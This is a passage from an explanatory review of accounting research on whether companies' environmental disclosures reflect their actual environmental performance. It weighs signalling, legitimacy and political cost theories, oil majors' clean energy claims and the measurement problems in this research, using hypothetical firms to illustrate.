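Accounting researchers reply that good firms back their promises by signalling, which means conveying a hidden quality through an act that is too costly or risky for a firm without it. In Clarkson's summary, superior performers point to objective performance indicators that inferior firms find difficult to mimic. Signalling differs slightly from the models above, in which something outside the firm keeps managers honest. A signal is credible because a bad firm would lose by copying it. Denby, for instance, cannot honestly match Marlow's figures without cleaning up.

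Cleaning up takes resources that poor performers may lack. In 2011, Clarkson and three co-authors published a study of 242 firms in four polluting industries between 1990 and 2003. They matched 41 firms that had improved their environmental standing within their industry with 41 that had remained poor. Two years before the change, the improvers already ranked about 15 percentile points higher on return on assets, a measure of profitability. The researchers concluded that only firms with enough money and management skill can pursue this kind of improvement. That would help to keep the signal credible for years, because a struggling company like Denby could not simply choose to match Marlow's environmental performance.

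### The positive results

Al-Tuwaijri and colleagues published one of the first clear positive results in 2004. According to Cho and colleagues, the study covered 198 large American firms in the Standard and Poor's 500 share index and measured performance as the share of toxic waste that a firm recycled. The disclosure score covered pollution-related items and rewarded the quality of each item as well as its presence. Firms that recycled more disclosed significantly more.

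The recycling share does not make a firm look worse merely for being large, but it can make a firm that produces a lot of waste look better than it should. A company that produces 1,000 tonnes of waste and recycles 900 scores 90% and has 100 tonnes left, while one that produces 50 tonnes and recycles half scores 50% and has 25 tonnes left.

Clarkson and colleagues met part of this objection in 2008 by using two measures of performance, the recycling share and toxic releases relative to sales. They studied 191 firms with 2003 data in pulp and paper, chemicals, oil and gas, metals and mining, and utilities. They counted only discretionary disclosures, in environmental and social responsibility reports and on websites, so legally required disclosures could not drive the result the way they did in Hughes's comparison.

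They developed their GRI-based index with a member of a GRI steering committee. It has 95 items, of which 79 are hard and 16 soft. The categories include governance, credibility, performance indicators, environmental spending, and claims about vision and strategy. Each performance indicator can earn up to six points. If Marlow published its energy use, it would earn one point for the figure and one more for each comparison it made with rivals, earlier years or a target. It would earn the last two points by giving the figure both in total and relative to output, and by breaking it down by plant or region.

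The hard items are demanding, and few firms earn many of the points. Clarkson shows the scores for 92 firms in 2003 from a later study that used the same index. About 36% published energy data, but only one firm compared its energy use with that of its peers. A clean firm that wanted to prove its superiority would seem to have good reason to make that comparison. Perhaps managers expected analysts to do it, or were less interested in signalling than the theory implies.

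The researchers then ranked the firms within each industry and estimated how disclosure varied with performance. In the table they have reversed the sign of toxic releases, so a positive number always means that cleaner firms disclosed more:

| Performance measure | Total score | Hard items | Soft items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of toxic waste recycled | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Toxic releases relative to sales (sign reversed) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

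All six coefficients are positive. Five are significant at the 5% level, and the sixth, for soft items against toxic releases, only at the 10% level. If both variables are percentile ranks, a firm ten percentiles higher on recycling would be about one and a half percentiles higher on total disclosure. So the tendency is real but slight, and a high disclosure score alone is weak evidence that a firm is clean.

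In the same study, Clarkson and colleagues made the best-known concession from the economic side. They took 61 good and 61 poor performers, classified by recycling share, and calculated how much of each firm's score came from soft items. The average was 34.23% for the good performers and 50.95% for the poor ones. They concluded, in a passage Clarkson quotes in the lecture, that socio-political theories, including legitimacy theory, are "robust in predicting what is being said". They thought that firms under threat put more weight on soft claims of commitment.

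The figures support a weaker conclusion than that. The soft scores in the table also rise with performance, so poor performers did not, on the whole, make more soft claims than good ones. Suppose Denby earns 4 points for soft items and 4 for hard items, while Marlow earns 8 and 16. Soft items make up half of Denby's score and a third of Marlow's, although Marlow makes twice as many soft claims. Denby's higher share could mean only that it has few hard facts worth publishing, as an economist would expect. The paper's interpretation may still be correct, but it needs evidence about why managers chose the soft items, which the shares alone do not provide.

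Later studies have found mixed results. Connors and Gao applied the same method to 324 US electric utilities and found a positive relation, while Ling followed the same framework with 74 US firms and found a negative one, as Cho and colleagues report. Clarkson and his co-authors themselves found a negative relation when they used the same index in Australia.

In *How does environmental performance map into environmental disclosure?*, Tadros and Magnan (2019) followed the same 78 firms for 14 years. They combined annual reports, 10-K filings and sustainability reports, so that a firm would not seem to disclose nothing merely because it had published the information in a different document. High performers disclosed more, and the researchers found little evidence that low performers used disclosure to legitimise their operations. However, economic and legitimacy factors both influenced disclosure,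 and their influence differed between high and low performers. All 78 firms came from environmentally sensitive industries, like those that Clarkson and his co-authors studied in 2008. Patten's negative relation was weakest in such industries, so neither positive result is strong evidence about firms in less sensitive ones, such as furniture making.

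## Political costs and polluting industries

A third group of researchers holds the political cost hypothesis. Like legitimacy theorists, they predict that polluters report more, but they take their view of managers from economics. They argue that managers are protecting money, and that polluters report more because new regulation, taxes and lawsuits would cost them a lot.

### Why a manager might prefer lower profits

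The idea of political costs originally concerned profits, not pollution. In *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards*, Watts and Zimmerman (1978) tried to explain why companies lobby over accounting rules. They assumed that managers weigh a rule's effect on taxes, regulation, their own pay, bookkeeping costs and political costs. Political costs are what a firm loses when governments act against it, for example through price controls or a special tax. Large firms with high profits are attractive targets for such action.

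Watts and Zimmerman's model therefore predicted that large firms would favour a new rule if it lowered their reported profits. All other firms would oppose it, provided the extra bookkeeping was expensive enough to make lobbying worthwhile. They checked this against the letters companies sent to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules, during its consultation on adjusting accounts for inflation, and found the letters consistent with the model.

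The same reasoning applies to a report on pollution, even if managers don't care what the neighbours think of their company. Suppose Denby's managers see a 20% chance of an order that would cost the company $10 million, an expected cost of $2 million. A report that costs $300,000 pays for itself if it cuts the chance by three percentage points. A company ten times as large, facing a $100 million order, needs a cut of only 0.3 points to recover the same cost.

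The calculation works less well for a rule that covers a whole industry. If Denby's report helped prevent the rule, Marlow would escape it too without having paid for the report, so both may prefer to leave the persuading to a trade association. The hypothesis is more convincing for costs that fall on a single firm, such as a refused permit, and in industries like oil, where a few companies are so large that each has enough at stake to act alone.

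### Regulators or the public

Legitimacy theorists and political cost theorists could agree that Denby will write the longer report but disagree about whom it is for. On the political cost view, the report is mainly for regulators, legislators and perhaps lawyers, and Denby wants to avoid financial costs. Legitimacy theorists think the audience also includes neighbours, who have no power to fine the company. The two views are nearly the same if the regulator is the "conferring public" that Denby worries about most.

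Some situations would still distinguish fear of political costs from a desire for public acceptance. Suppose an agency proposes tighter permits for solvent waste and no newspaper covers it. A manager who fears political costs would respond, while one who wants public acceptance would have no reason to. Or suppose a bill dies in committee while residents are still protesting at Denby's gates. If next year's report is much shorter, Denby was probably writing for the legislature. Researchers can also use share prices to estimate how much investors expect a threatened rule to cost each firm, then check whether the firms with the most to lose report more.

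The political cost hypothesis doesn't always predict more disclosure, as the 1997 Canadian study of clean-up liabilities showed. Disclosure can also lead to lawsuits. Robinson, Skinner and Wang observe that these are becoming more common in the United States, where shareholders can sue a company for misstating or omitting information that matters to investors.

### Four reasons to report

Researchers generally expect oil, chemical and mining firms to report more than others, and routinely control for industry. There are at least four possible reasons. These firms face a greater threat of regulation, the public watches them more closely, many are very large, and they have more to report, such as a refinery's spills, permits and filters.

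Two hypothetical firms help separate these reasons. Selby is a metal-plating workshop with 40 employees. It releases far more toxic waste than its size would suggest, and hardly anyone outside its town has heard of it. Ashdown is a national insurance company that has 40,000 employees and pollutes very little.

| Reason to report | Selby (small, dirty) | Ashdown (large, clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of regulation | Reports if regulators are looking at plating and the likely cost exceeds the cost of reporting | Reports little about the environment |
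| Public visibility | Reports little | Reports a lot |
| Size | Reports little | Reports a lot |
| More to report | Reports a lot for its size | Reports little |

Visibility and size lead to the same predictions here because most large firms are also well known. To separate their effects, a researcher needs a well-known small firm, such as a workshop that recently poisoned a stream, or a little-known large one, such as a maker of industrial valves.

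Watts and Zimmerman expect large firms to face higher political costs, which would give them more reason to report. But large firms also find reporting easier, because they have the staff and the cost is small relative to their sales. A finding that large firms report more would therefore fit either explanation. Size does seem to matter. Smirnow (2020), in *Do voluntary disclosure standards work?*, cites a 2017 KPMG survey in which 47% of the 4,900 large companies surveyed claimed to use the GRI guidelines, against 70% of the 250 largest in the world.

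Patten's 2002 results suggested that people may watch a notorious industry however much its firms pollute. In *Corporate environmental sustainability disclosures and environmental risk*, Dobler, Lajili and Zéghal (2015) looked for differences within the polluting sectors among American firms in the Standard and Poor's 500. As a stand-in for public pressure, they used the environmental risk each firm described in its risk reporting. Firms with more environmental risk disclosed more, while environmental performance made no difference. This supports the idea that exposure to public pressure matters more than pollution itself. However, a company that writes at length about everything could score high on both risk and disclosure, and a company with many environmental risks also has more to report. The researchers got similar results with other measures of risk, disclosure and performance, which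 makes the first problem less worrying than the second.

### Small sums, prominently disclosed

Pollution-control spending gives a cleaner test, because the firms that disclose it all report the same kind of fact. Cho, Freedman and Patten (2012), in *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures*, asked why only some companies publish what they spend on lasting equipment such as filters. They sampled Fortune 500 companies in industries that report to the Toxics Release Inventory and also fall under federal rules on warning workers about hazardous chemicals.

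They considered three explanations. One was that companies disclosed the sums because they were financially material, but the vast majority were not. A company that invests $2 billion a year might, for instance, report spending $6 million on scrubbers. Companies that disclosed nothing probably had no material sums to report either, so the question is why any company published such small figures.

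Voluntary disclosure theorists argue that a firm might disclose its spending on pollution control equipment to show that it is serious about reducing pollution. If so, its environmental record should be good, or at least improve once the equipment is running. Cho, Freedman and Patten found that firms that disclosed this spending did not improve afterwards relative to other firms. They also found that firms with worse records were more likely to disclose, after controlling for size and industry.

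They concluded that companies use the figure strategically to deal with political and regulatory concerns. This resembles the political cost hypothesis, but their tests compared voluntary disclosure theory with legitimacy theory, and the result does not show whether managers had regulators or the public in mind. The controls make it unlikely that size or industry alone explains the pattern. Dirtier plants may still need more equipment, so having more to report could partly explain it. The sample also excludes firms like Selby.

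*The Disclosure of Environmental Capital Expenditures*, another study of the same kind of disclosure, got the opposite result. Among American electric utilities, the companies with lower emission rates for three greenhouse gases were more likely to publish their environmental capital spending. They also invested more overall and performed better financially, which fits voluntary disclosure theory.

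Both results may be right, because greenhouse gas rates and toxic releases measure different things, and a utility can do well on one and badly on the other. Utilities are also unusual in that state regulators set prices for many of them, taking capital spending into account. A utility that publicises its investment may therefore be arguing for higher prices, a political motive that has little to do with hiding pollution.

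### Lobbying and voluntary standards

A firm that fears regulation can also try to influence legislators directly. Cho, Patten and Roberts (*Corporate Political Strategy*, 2006) examined how companies' political spending relates to their environmental performance and disclosure, and argued that the behaviour they describe reflects "a significant lapse in ethical conduct". That criticism makes sense if companies use political spending and disclosure together to fend off environmental policy.

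Clean firms may also have reasons to lobby. In *Corporate environmental performance and lobbying*, Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch propose that the relation between greenhouse gas emissions and lobbying is U-shaped, with the cleanest and the dirtiest firms spending more than those in between. They note that firms spent over a billion dollars on lobbying about climate legislation between 2006 and 2009, and that most people assume the money went into opposing it. But if a new rule would cost Denby $10 million and its competitor Marlow nothing, Marlow should want the rule. Regulation may therefore be an opportunity for the cleanest firm in an industry, a case that the political cost hypothesis, as usually stated, largely leaves out.

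Smirnow's thesis is a useful check on all this because it stays within the extractive sector. She followed American and Canadian firms from 2009 to 2018 and asked whether those that claimed to use the GRI guidelines reported and performed better. Nobody enforces such claims, so a struggling mining company could make one for show. She took disclosure quality scores from Bloomberg and performance scores from Thomson Reuters, both covering environmental, social and governance matters.

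Firms that claimed to use the GRI guidelines had better disclosure, even after controlling for performance, and those that claimed the more demanding application levels had better disclosure still. This is evidence against the idea that the GRI label is meaningless. Adopters also performed better on average, but their better disclosure accounted for this. Among firms with equally good disclosure, adopters performed slightly worse than non-adopters.

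That reversal is hard to interpret. Smirnow thinks it fits neither signalling nor legitimacy theory, because most adopters were above average on both disclosure and performance. Among firms that disclose equally, those with weaker records may feel more need of a recognised label. Whatever the explanation, firms in the same sector in two neighbouring countries made different choices, so a threat to the whole industry cannot be the only reason they report.

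### What oil companies say about clean energy

Researchers can make a similar comparison for oil companies, with better data on what the companies do. In *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell*, Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022) compared what the four companies said with what they did from 2009 to 2020. They first counted 39 terms, such as "net zero" and "solar", in the annual reports. Shell's mentions of "renewable" rose from 3 to 91, and BP's use of terms about climate change rose from 22 to 326. Chevron used the word "climate" 45 times in the whole period, while BP used it 171 times in 2020 alone. ExxonMobil published only summary reports until 2020, so its word frequencies are hard to compare with the others'.

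They then scored each company every year on 25 indicators, 14 for pledges and disclosure and 11 for actions. A step towards clean energy earned one point and a step away from it lost one. Pledges rose steadily, especially at BP and Shell after 2016, but actions lagged behind in most years. BP announced in its 2019 report that it would shift investment away from oil and gas, and in the same year added 58,000 square kilometres of new exploration acreage. Shell promised to spend $1–2 billion a year on renewables from 2018 to 2020. It published a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion.

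The gap between the companies' claims and their actions was largest in their spending. Between 2010 and the third quarter of 2018, BP put a little over 2% of its capital spending into clean energy, Shell 1.33%, and the two American companies about 0.2% each. Li, Trencher and Asuka concluded that accusations of greenwashing, meaning claims that exceed a company's real performance, are well founded.

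Within this group, though, the companies that said the most also did the most, as voluntary disclosure theorists predict. BP and Shell led Chevron and ExxonMobil in words, pledges and investment. The gap between each company's words and its actions seems to fit legitimacy theory better. A study can find both patterns because comparing firms with one another is different from comparing each firm's reports with its own actions.

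The four companies are all very large and well known, and they sell similar products, so size and visibility do little to explain why Chevron discloses so much less than BP. The researchers suspect that European governments' tougher climate policies played a part, along with differences in leadership and experience. The role of policy would fit the idea that companies disclose more when they face the threat of regulation. BP also had more clean energy to report. Four companies are too few to choose between these explanations.

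InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks how companies try to influence climate policy, compared five oil majors' public messages, including advertising, press releases, speeches and social media posts, with their investment plans. Al-Monitor's *Energy majors exaggerating green performance* (2022) reports that 60% of the messages contained at least one green claim, while the companies planned to put 12% of their 2022 investment into low-carbon activities. Eco-Business' *All talk?* adds that fewer than half of Chevron's messages made green claims, and that the chief executives made more such claims than their companies did, particularly on LinkedIn.

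### How fair are these comparisons?

The 60% and the 12% need not match, because a company can mention its emissions target in every speech without implying that it invests only in wind farms. InfluenceMap also counted messages that promoted gas as part of the solution, which some readers would consider a debatable claim about energy policy and others greenwashing.

The investment figures depend heavily on definitions. In Kyoto University's summary of the study by Li, Trencher and Asuka (2022), Trencher says that each company defines clean energy investment differently, and that the companies disclose so little that the team had to rely on third-party data. European Business Review cites an International Energy Agency estimate that clean energy made up about 1% of oil and gas companies' capital spending in 2020, while InfluenceMap's figure for the five majors two years later was 12%. The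 gap may reflect a real increase, a different group of companies or a broader definition of clean energy.

Timing is a more serious problem for the 2022 study. BP and Shell made most of their pledges after 2016, and the investment data stop in 2018. A defender of the companies could say that they had announced a change of direction but had not yet invested in it.

Later evidence has mostly gone against that defence. *Oil and gas industry's marginal share of global renewable energy* (2025) covers the 250 largest oil and gas producers, which account for 88% of the world's output. According to Outlook Business' *World's Largest Oil, Gas Companies Involved in Under 1.5% Renewable Energy Projects*, these companies own about 1.42% of the renewable capacity in operation worldwide. According to *Oil companies are not 'part of the solution'* (2025), from the campaigners' newsletter ExxonKnews, Shell's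 chief executive said in 2020 that people should not call Shell an oil company. Five years later, renewable sources supplied 0.35% of the primary energy that Shell produced.

The 1.42% figure also needs careful interpretation. It is the companies' share of the world's wind, solar, hydro and geothermal power, much of which was built by governments and electricity companies, so even a sincere oil company would start from a low base. It excludes biofuels and carbon capture, which some oil companies prefer. The companies also differ widely. TotalEnergies has about 14.6 gigawatts of renewable capacity, according to Mongabay's *Big Oil isn't part of the clean energy push despite its claims* (2025), while one of the researchers says that American oil and gas companies have effectively none.

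BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found that seven leading oil and gas companies cut low-carbon investment by almost two thirds in 2025, to its lowest level since 2019 (reported in Holder, *Oil and gas majors slashed low carbon spending by 65 per cent*). TPI Centre's *Oil and gas companies set to increase production and ignore climate commitments* (June 2026) covered 16 oil and gas companies and six mining companies, none of which had plans to diversify on the scale needed for net zero emissions by 2050.

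Companies may have meant their pledges and later changed their minds. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie argues in *Majors' capital allocation in a stuttering energy transition* that low-carbon projects have not offered oil investors enough reward for the risk, and treats BP's decision to sharply cut such investment as confirmation. On that account, the 2020 pledges were bad forecasts rather than deceptions. Readers who trusted them were misled either way, but the distinction matters for the theories because a manager who sincerely expects to build wind farms is not using the report as a substitute for building them. Checking whether each company announced its cuts as prominently as its pledges might help distinguish bad forecasts from deceptions.

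## Hard figures and soft statements

An oil company can easily print a pledge to become greener, but a table of its yearly spending on wind farms may embarrass it. Some researchers use this difference to reconcile legitimacy theory with voluntary disclosure theory. They argue that good performers publish hard figures that poor performers cannot match, while poor performers publish soft statements that are easy to make. If so, voluntary disclosure theory explains the hard items in a report and legitimacy theory explains the soft ones.

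Say that Marlow's report contains 30 hard items and 8 soft ones, and Denby's contains 12 hard and 20 soft. Which firm discloses more depends on what a researcher counts:

| Measure | Marlow (clean) | Denby (dirty) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 38 | 32 |
| Number of sentences | 54 | 72 |
| Points for detail | 98 | 56 |
| Hard items as a share of all items | 79% | 38% |

The sentence count assumes that a hard item takes one sentence and a soft item three. The points follow a common scheme, described by Danisch (2021) in *The Relationship of CSR Performance and Voluntary CSR Disclosure Extent*, which gives three points to a quantitative item, two to a specific one and one to a general one. Here every hard item is quantitative and every soft item is general. The last measure comes from *Does environmental reporting reflect environmental performance?*, a study of polluting industries in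 China.

A researcher who measured length would find evidence for legitimacy theory in these two reports, and one who counted items would find evidence for voluntary disclosure theory. When hard and soft items are scored separately, Marlow leads by 18 hard items and Denby by 12 soft ones. Reconciling the theories requires both that good performers report more hard items and that poor performers report more soft ones. Clarkson and colleagues (2008) found that soft items made up a larger share of poor performers' disclosures, but this is not enough to show that those firms reported more soft items.

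### A test on European companies

Hummel and Schlick (2016), in *The Relationship between Sustainability Performance and Sustainability Disclosure*, tested the idea on the 2011 disclosures of 195 listed European companies. They looked for seven environmental indicators (such as water withdrawal and waste) and seven social ones (such as staff turnover and child labour). Disclosure on an indicator counted as high-quality if the company gave a number for the whole business that met the minimum requirements of the GRI guidelines. Any other information on the topic counted as low-quality. Each company received a separate score for each kind of disclosure.

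Hummel and Schlick measured companies' performance with eight indicators, including energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, accident rates and the share of women in the highest corporate bodies. On each indicator they scored the companies in an industry group from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then averaged the scores. Better performers scored higher on high-quality disclosure, while poorer performers scored higher on low-quality disclosure. Hummel and Schlick argue that investors can judge a company's true performance only from high-quality information, so poor performers prefer to be vague.

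The performance figures came from the companies themselves, so a false figure could distort both sides of the comparison. About 68% of the companies had paid an outside party to check their reports, and both results held among companies with and without such a check. For the 62 without one, Hummel and Schlick looked for corrections in the following year's report and for criticism in a database that screens more than 80,000 media and other outside sources, and found no cause for concern. They also got similar results when they measured performance by membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a share index of companies rated highly on sustainability.

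A harder problem is that the scoring makes the two results depend on each other. An indicator cannot count as both high-quality and low-quality, so a company that replaces a vague paragraph about waste with a proper figure gains a point on one score and loses a point on the other. A company with proper figures for all 14 indicators must score zero for low-quality disclosure. Good performers may therefore score low on vague disclosure simply because they gave figures instead. Hummel and Schlick tested the two hypotheses on separate random subsamples, but they used the same scoring rule in each.

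The finding about poor performers is still informative. They could have left those topics out, but they wrote something vague instead, which is odd if their only readers are investors who assume the worst.

*You Cannot Hide Forever Luke* (Touboul and Kozan, 2020) suggests why a company might do this. Disclosure shows that a company follows the norm of reporting, but it also reveals how the company performs. A vague paragraph may let Denby conform without revealing much. The study compares extensive with limited disclosure, not hard with soft, across 2,522 firms from 58 countries between 2002 and 2010. Poor performers that limited their disclosure did better financially in the short term but not in the long term. If vague paragraphs work the same way, Denby's advantage should wear off, so a manager who expects to stay for ten years should eventually publish the figures, though one who expects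 to leave next year may not.

### Targets with and without numbers

Targets are useful for testing the reconciliation because a company can express much the same intention in a hard or a soft form. In *An Empirical Investigation of U.K. Environmental Targets Disclosure*, Moussa, Kotb and Helfaya (2021) collected the environmental targets published from 2005 to 2013 by companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest firms on the London Stock Exchange. They classed a target as hard if it had a number and a date. The retailer Kingfisher, for example, aimed to cut carbon emissions from its delivery fleets by 20% by 2020, compared with 2010–11. Lloyds Bank's promise to reduce its overall waste was a soft target. Marks & Spencer's target was semi-hard because it promised a further 20% cut in carbon emissions from store energy but gave no date.

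About 40% of the targets were hard and 20% soft. Most of the rest had a date but no number. The hard share rose from about 35% in 2005 to 47% in 2013. Firms with better environmental performance published more hard targets, as the reconciliation predicts. But performance was unrelated to the number of soft or semi-hard targets, so the study does not support the claim that poor performers publish more soft statements.

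Moussa and colleagues nevertheless interpret soft targets as a way to manage a company's image, partly because polluting industries relied on them more. About 48% of targets in finance and property were hard, against at most about 35% in the most environmentally sensitive industries. This gap may be weaker evidence of image management than it seems. A bank's targets may concern office lighting and business travel, where a 20% cut is easy to promise and fairly easy to deliver, while a mining company that gives a number and a date takes a bigger risk.

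The link between performance and hard targets may also be partly circular. The performance score came from a commercial database and reflects, among other things, how well a company uses "best management practices". Setting proper targets is presumably one of those practices, so a company could raise its score by publishing them.

### Steering clear of what matters to investors

A poor performer could also publish plenty of information while avoiding whatever might hurt its share price. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* tests this with 929 US firms and 176 types of environmental information. It uses lists from the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board, a non-profit body that identifies which issues are likely to matter to investors in each industry. Some of the financially immaterial information concerns general commitments, such as whether the company has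 an environmental management system.

Poor performers devoted a slightly smaller share of their disclosure to financially material information, and a slightly larger share to general commitments and to issues that attract little attention. On average, 22% of a firm's disclosure was material. Going from the best possible performance score to the worst lowers that share by about 1.6 percentage points and raises the share of general commitments by about 1.3. These differences are statistically significant but too small to identify a polluter from its disclosure.

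The same study found no sign that poor performers greenwash more than good ones. Poor performers published a higher ratio of unfavourable to favourable information. Both groups' disclosures became more favourable over time, with a larger shift among good performers. The study suggests that poor performers disclose to avoid financial trouble, not to impress anyone. This explanation is closer to the political cost hypothesis than to the idea that polluters use green claims to hide their record.

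Material information also differs from hard information. If Denby published an exact count of the trees on its land, the figure would be hard but of no interest to investors. The study therefore supports the general idea that poor performers choose carefully what to report, but it is weaker evidence about hard and soft disclosure in particular.

### The best and the worst

In 2011, Dawkins and Fraas proposed a competing way to reconcile the two theories, which distinguishes between types of firms instead of types of statements. They suggested a U-shaped relationship in which the best and worst environmental performers disclose the most. A third hypothetical solvent maker, Tilbury, releases 300 tonnes a year. Its record isn't impressive enough to advertise and it faces no protests, so it has little reason to publish much.

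Dawkins and Fraas found this U-shaped pattern among companies in the Standard and Poor's 500 that Ceres, one of GRI's founders, had asked about climate change. More visible companies disclosed more, but visibility did not alter the shape. Their *Coming Clean* (2011), published the same year, also used Ceres ratings of companies in that index, but it found a positive relation between performance and disclosure, and visibility affected that relation. Since the two papers studied much the same group of companies, the shape probably depends a good deal on how the researchers measured performance and fitted the curve.

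The Chinese evidence is more consistent. *The relationship between corporate environmental performance and environmental disclosure* (Meng, Zeng and colleagues, 2014) covers 533 listed companies, among which good and poor performers both disclosed more than those in the middle. *Corporate environmental performance, environmental information disclosure, and financial performance* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) reports a U-shaped relationship between performance and disclosure in 475 listed companies in 2013 and 2014.

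Meng and colleagues also found that poor performers published more soft information and good performers more solid information, so the two reconciliations can hold in the same data. If Tilbury publishes 16 hard items and 12 soft ones, the totals are 32 for Denby, 28 for Tilbury and 38 for Marlow, which is a U-shape. Yet hard items rise from the dirtiest firm to the cleanest (12, 16, 30) and soft items fall (20, 12, 8). The U appears because most of the rise in hard items comes between Tilbury and Marlow, while most of the fall in soft items comes between Denby and Tilbury. If both changed at a constant rate, the total would follow a straight line and the middle firm could not have the lowest total.

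Meng and colleagues concluded that environmental disclosure may not be a valid way to tell good performers from poor ones in China. That is fair for the amount of disclosure, but it seems too pessimistic for readers willing to separate the solid information from the rest, since the study found that the solid information differs between good and poor performers.

### Who decides what is hard?

Researchers define hard and soft disclosure differently. Hummel and Schlick counted a figure as high-quality disclosure only if it covered the whole company. If Denby published exact releases for three of its four plants, it would earn a point for low-quality disclosure, just as it would for a sentence about caring for rivers. Their "low-quality" category therefore includes some information that outsiders can check.

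Moussa and colleagues gave three points to a target with a number but no date and two to a target with a date but no number, reasoning that "what you can measure, you can manage". One could argue that the date matters more, because a company can never miss a target that has no deadline.

Danisch avoided such judgements in his study of 144 voluntary reports by German listed companies from 2015 to 2018. A report received one point for each GRI indicator that its index listed with a reference, whatever the company had written about it. This removes the researcher's discretion but gives the company more, since a vague paragraph scores as much as a table. Even so, firms with better environmental performance covered more environmental indicators, so researchers can find a positive relation without separating hard from soft disclosures. He found no relation between social performance and social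 disclosure. Hummel and Schlick averaged environmental and social performance, which could hide such a difference.

A firm can also mislead with accurate hard figures by choosing which ones to publish. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, describe firms that appear transparent by reporting their relatively benign impacts while hiding their true performance. Denby could publish exact figures for office electricity, recycled paper and water use, and leave out its 900 tonnes. In the UK study, the oil company Tullow had on average 26 targets on procedures for handling environmental complaints and none on energy, emissions or transport.

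Even when a company reports a figure on the right topic, it can choose which figure to give. If Denby doubled its output and cut releases per litre of solvent by a quarter, it could truthfully announce a 25% improvement while its total releases rose from 900 to 1,350 tonnes. A fixed checklist limits this kind of selection because a company earns no points for a topic it leaves out, but this applies only to topics on the list. Hummel and Schlick's 14 indicators include neither spills nor fines.

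### Predicted or fitted afterwards?

The idea that each theory is right about one kind of disclosure came partly from Clarkson and colleagues' attempt to explain the soft items in poor performers' scores. An explanation that researchers devise after seeing the data will naturally fit those data. Hummel and Schlick gave the idea a better test by stating both hypotheses and then testing them on companies from another continent in another year.

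The claim about hard figures has held up well. Good performers published more of them in the American, European, Chinese and British studies. The evidence for the claim about soft statements is weaker. Hummel and Schlick support it, as do Meng and colleagues, but the British study found no relation, and in the 2008 American study the soft scores rose slightly with performance.

Economists could also explain the whole pattern without legitimacy theory. If soft statements cost almost nothing, a polluter has reason to print them even if they persuade only a few customers, and a clean firm with good figures has less need of them. To show that companies make soft statements to gain public acceptance, researchers would have to find that companies publish more of them when public pressure grows but their pollution stays the same. Meng and colleagues came closest to showing this. They found that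 poor performers disclosed more after being exposed as environmental violators, but avoided mentioning the violation or the penalty.

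## Measuring disclosure and performance

The comparison of Marlow's and Denby's reports gave different results depending on whether a researcher counted sentences, items or points. Results for environmental performance also vary with the measure used, so the sign of the correlation between disclosure and performance can depend on how researchers measure each one.

### Counting words and scoring content

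The simplest way to measure disclosure is to count the words, sentences or pages that a company devotes to the environment. The choice of unit probably matters little, since Eakpisankit and Pirzada, in *Comparative Environmental Disclosure Practices*, studied leading British and American firms in 2018 and 2019 and found that their different measures of volume correlated strongly. But a paragraph of slogans counts for as much as an equally long paragraph of emission figures. The American firms disclosed significantly more. Eakpisankit and Pirzada interpret their findings as support for legitimacy theory, partly because they treat volume as a sign that a firm is seeking legitimacy, but a firm with good news also has reason to write more.

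A presence-or-absence list gives a company one point for each topic it mentions. Cho and Roberts used such a list for company websites. Ten paragraphs on recycling earn the same point as one, so neither padding nor thoroughness on a topic raises the score. Some researchers reduce the list to a single question. As Cho and colleagues report, Dhaliwal and three co-authors (2011) recorded only whether an American firm had issued its first separate report on social responsibility.

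Wiseman (1982) gave each disclosed item one to three points depending on its precision. This is the scale that gave Marlow's report 98 points and Denby's 56. Many later researchers reused or adapted the index. It captures detail that a plain list misses, but the weights depend on judgement, and reporting a trivial sum spent on litter bins earns as many points as a full account of toxic releases. Disclosing lawsuits can also earn points, which favours polluters.

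GRI-based indices, such as the one Clarkson and colleagues published in 2008, separate checkable information from general statements better than Wiseman's index does. Scoring them takes a lot of work, so samples tend to be small.

Researchers can avoid that work by using a third party's disclosure scores, as Smirnow did with Bloomberg's, but they then depend on the third party's judgements. *Measuring corporate environmental performance*, a study of 15 American chemical and consumer goods firms, used two scores for the quality of reporting. The researchers built one from seven questions, including whether the chief executive had signed the environmental policy and how many clicks it took to reach the policy from the home page. The other came from the Roberts Environmental Center at Claremont McKenna College. The two scores agreed fairly well overall, but the cleaning products company Ecolab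 ranked third on one and eleventh on the other.

### Pounds, dollars and toxicity

Pollution seems easier to measure because firms report it in pounds. Suppose firm A releases 10 million pounds of toxic chemicals a year and has worldwide sales of $20 billion. Firm B releases 2 million pounds and has sales of $1 billion, all in the United States. Firm A publishes the longer report.

| Yardstick | Firm A | Firm B | Worse performer | Theory supported |
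|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total releases | 10 million pounds | 2 million pounds | A | Legitimacy theory |
| Releases per $1,000 of worldwide sales | 0.5 pounds | 2 pounds | B | Voluntary disclosure theory |
| Releases per $1,000 of US sales | 2 pounds | 2 pounds | Neither | Neither |

The last row assumes that A makes only $5 billion of its sales in the United States. The Toxics Release Inventory covers only American sites, so dividing its figures by worldwide sales makes any company that produces and sells a lot abroad look cleaner than it is. This is a problem for the 15 firms. In 2005, Dow made only 38% of its sales in the region around its home plants, and the cosmetics company Avon made about 26%.

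Total releases suit legitimacy theory, and releases per dollar of sales suit voluntary disclosure theory. A resident downwind of firm A is exposed to its total releases and has no reason to care about its sales. An investor comparing the two firms' plants may learn more from releases per dollar, because a large firm will release more than a small one even if its plants are equally clean. The choice of measure doesn't determine the result, though. Patten divided releases by revenue in 2002 and still found that dirtier firms disclosed more.

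Among the 15 firms, those with better reporting tended to have higher total releases, with a correlation of 0.62. When the researchers divided releases by total sales, the correlation fell to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that large firms may have more resources for good reporting. Even so, DuPont and Dow ranked first and second for reporting and had the highest releases relative to sales, while Avon had the lowest and one of the worst reporting scores.

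Weighting releases by the harm they may do, as the Toxic 100 does, also changes the ranking. Six of the firms moved between the best, middle and worst groups when the ranking used the EPA's risk scores instead of pounds released. Merck, for example, rose from eighth to third.

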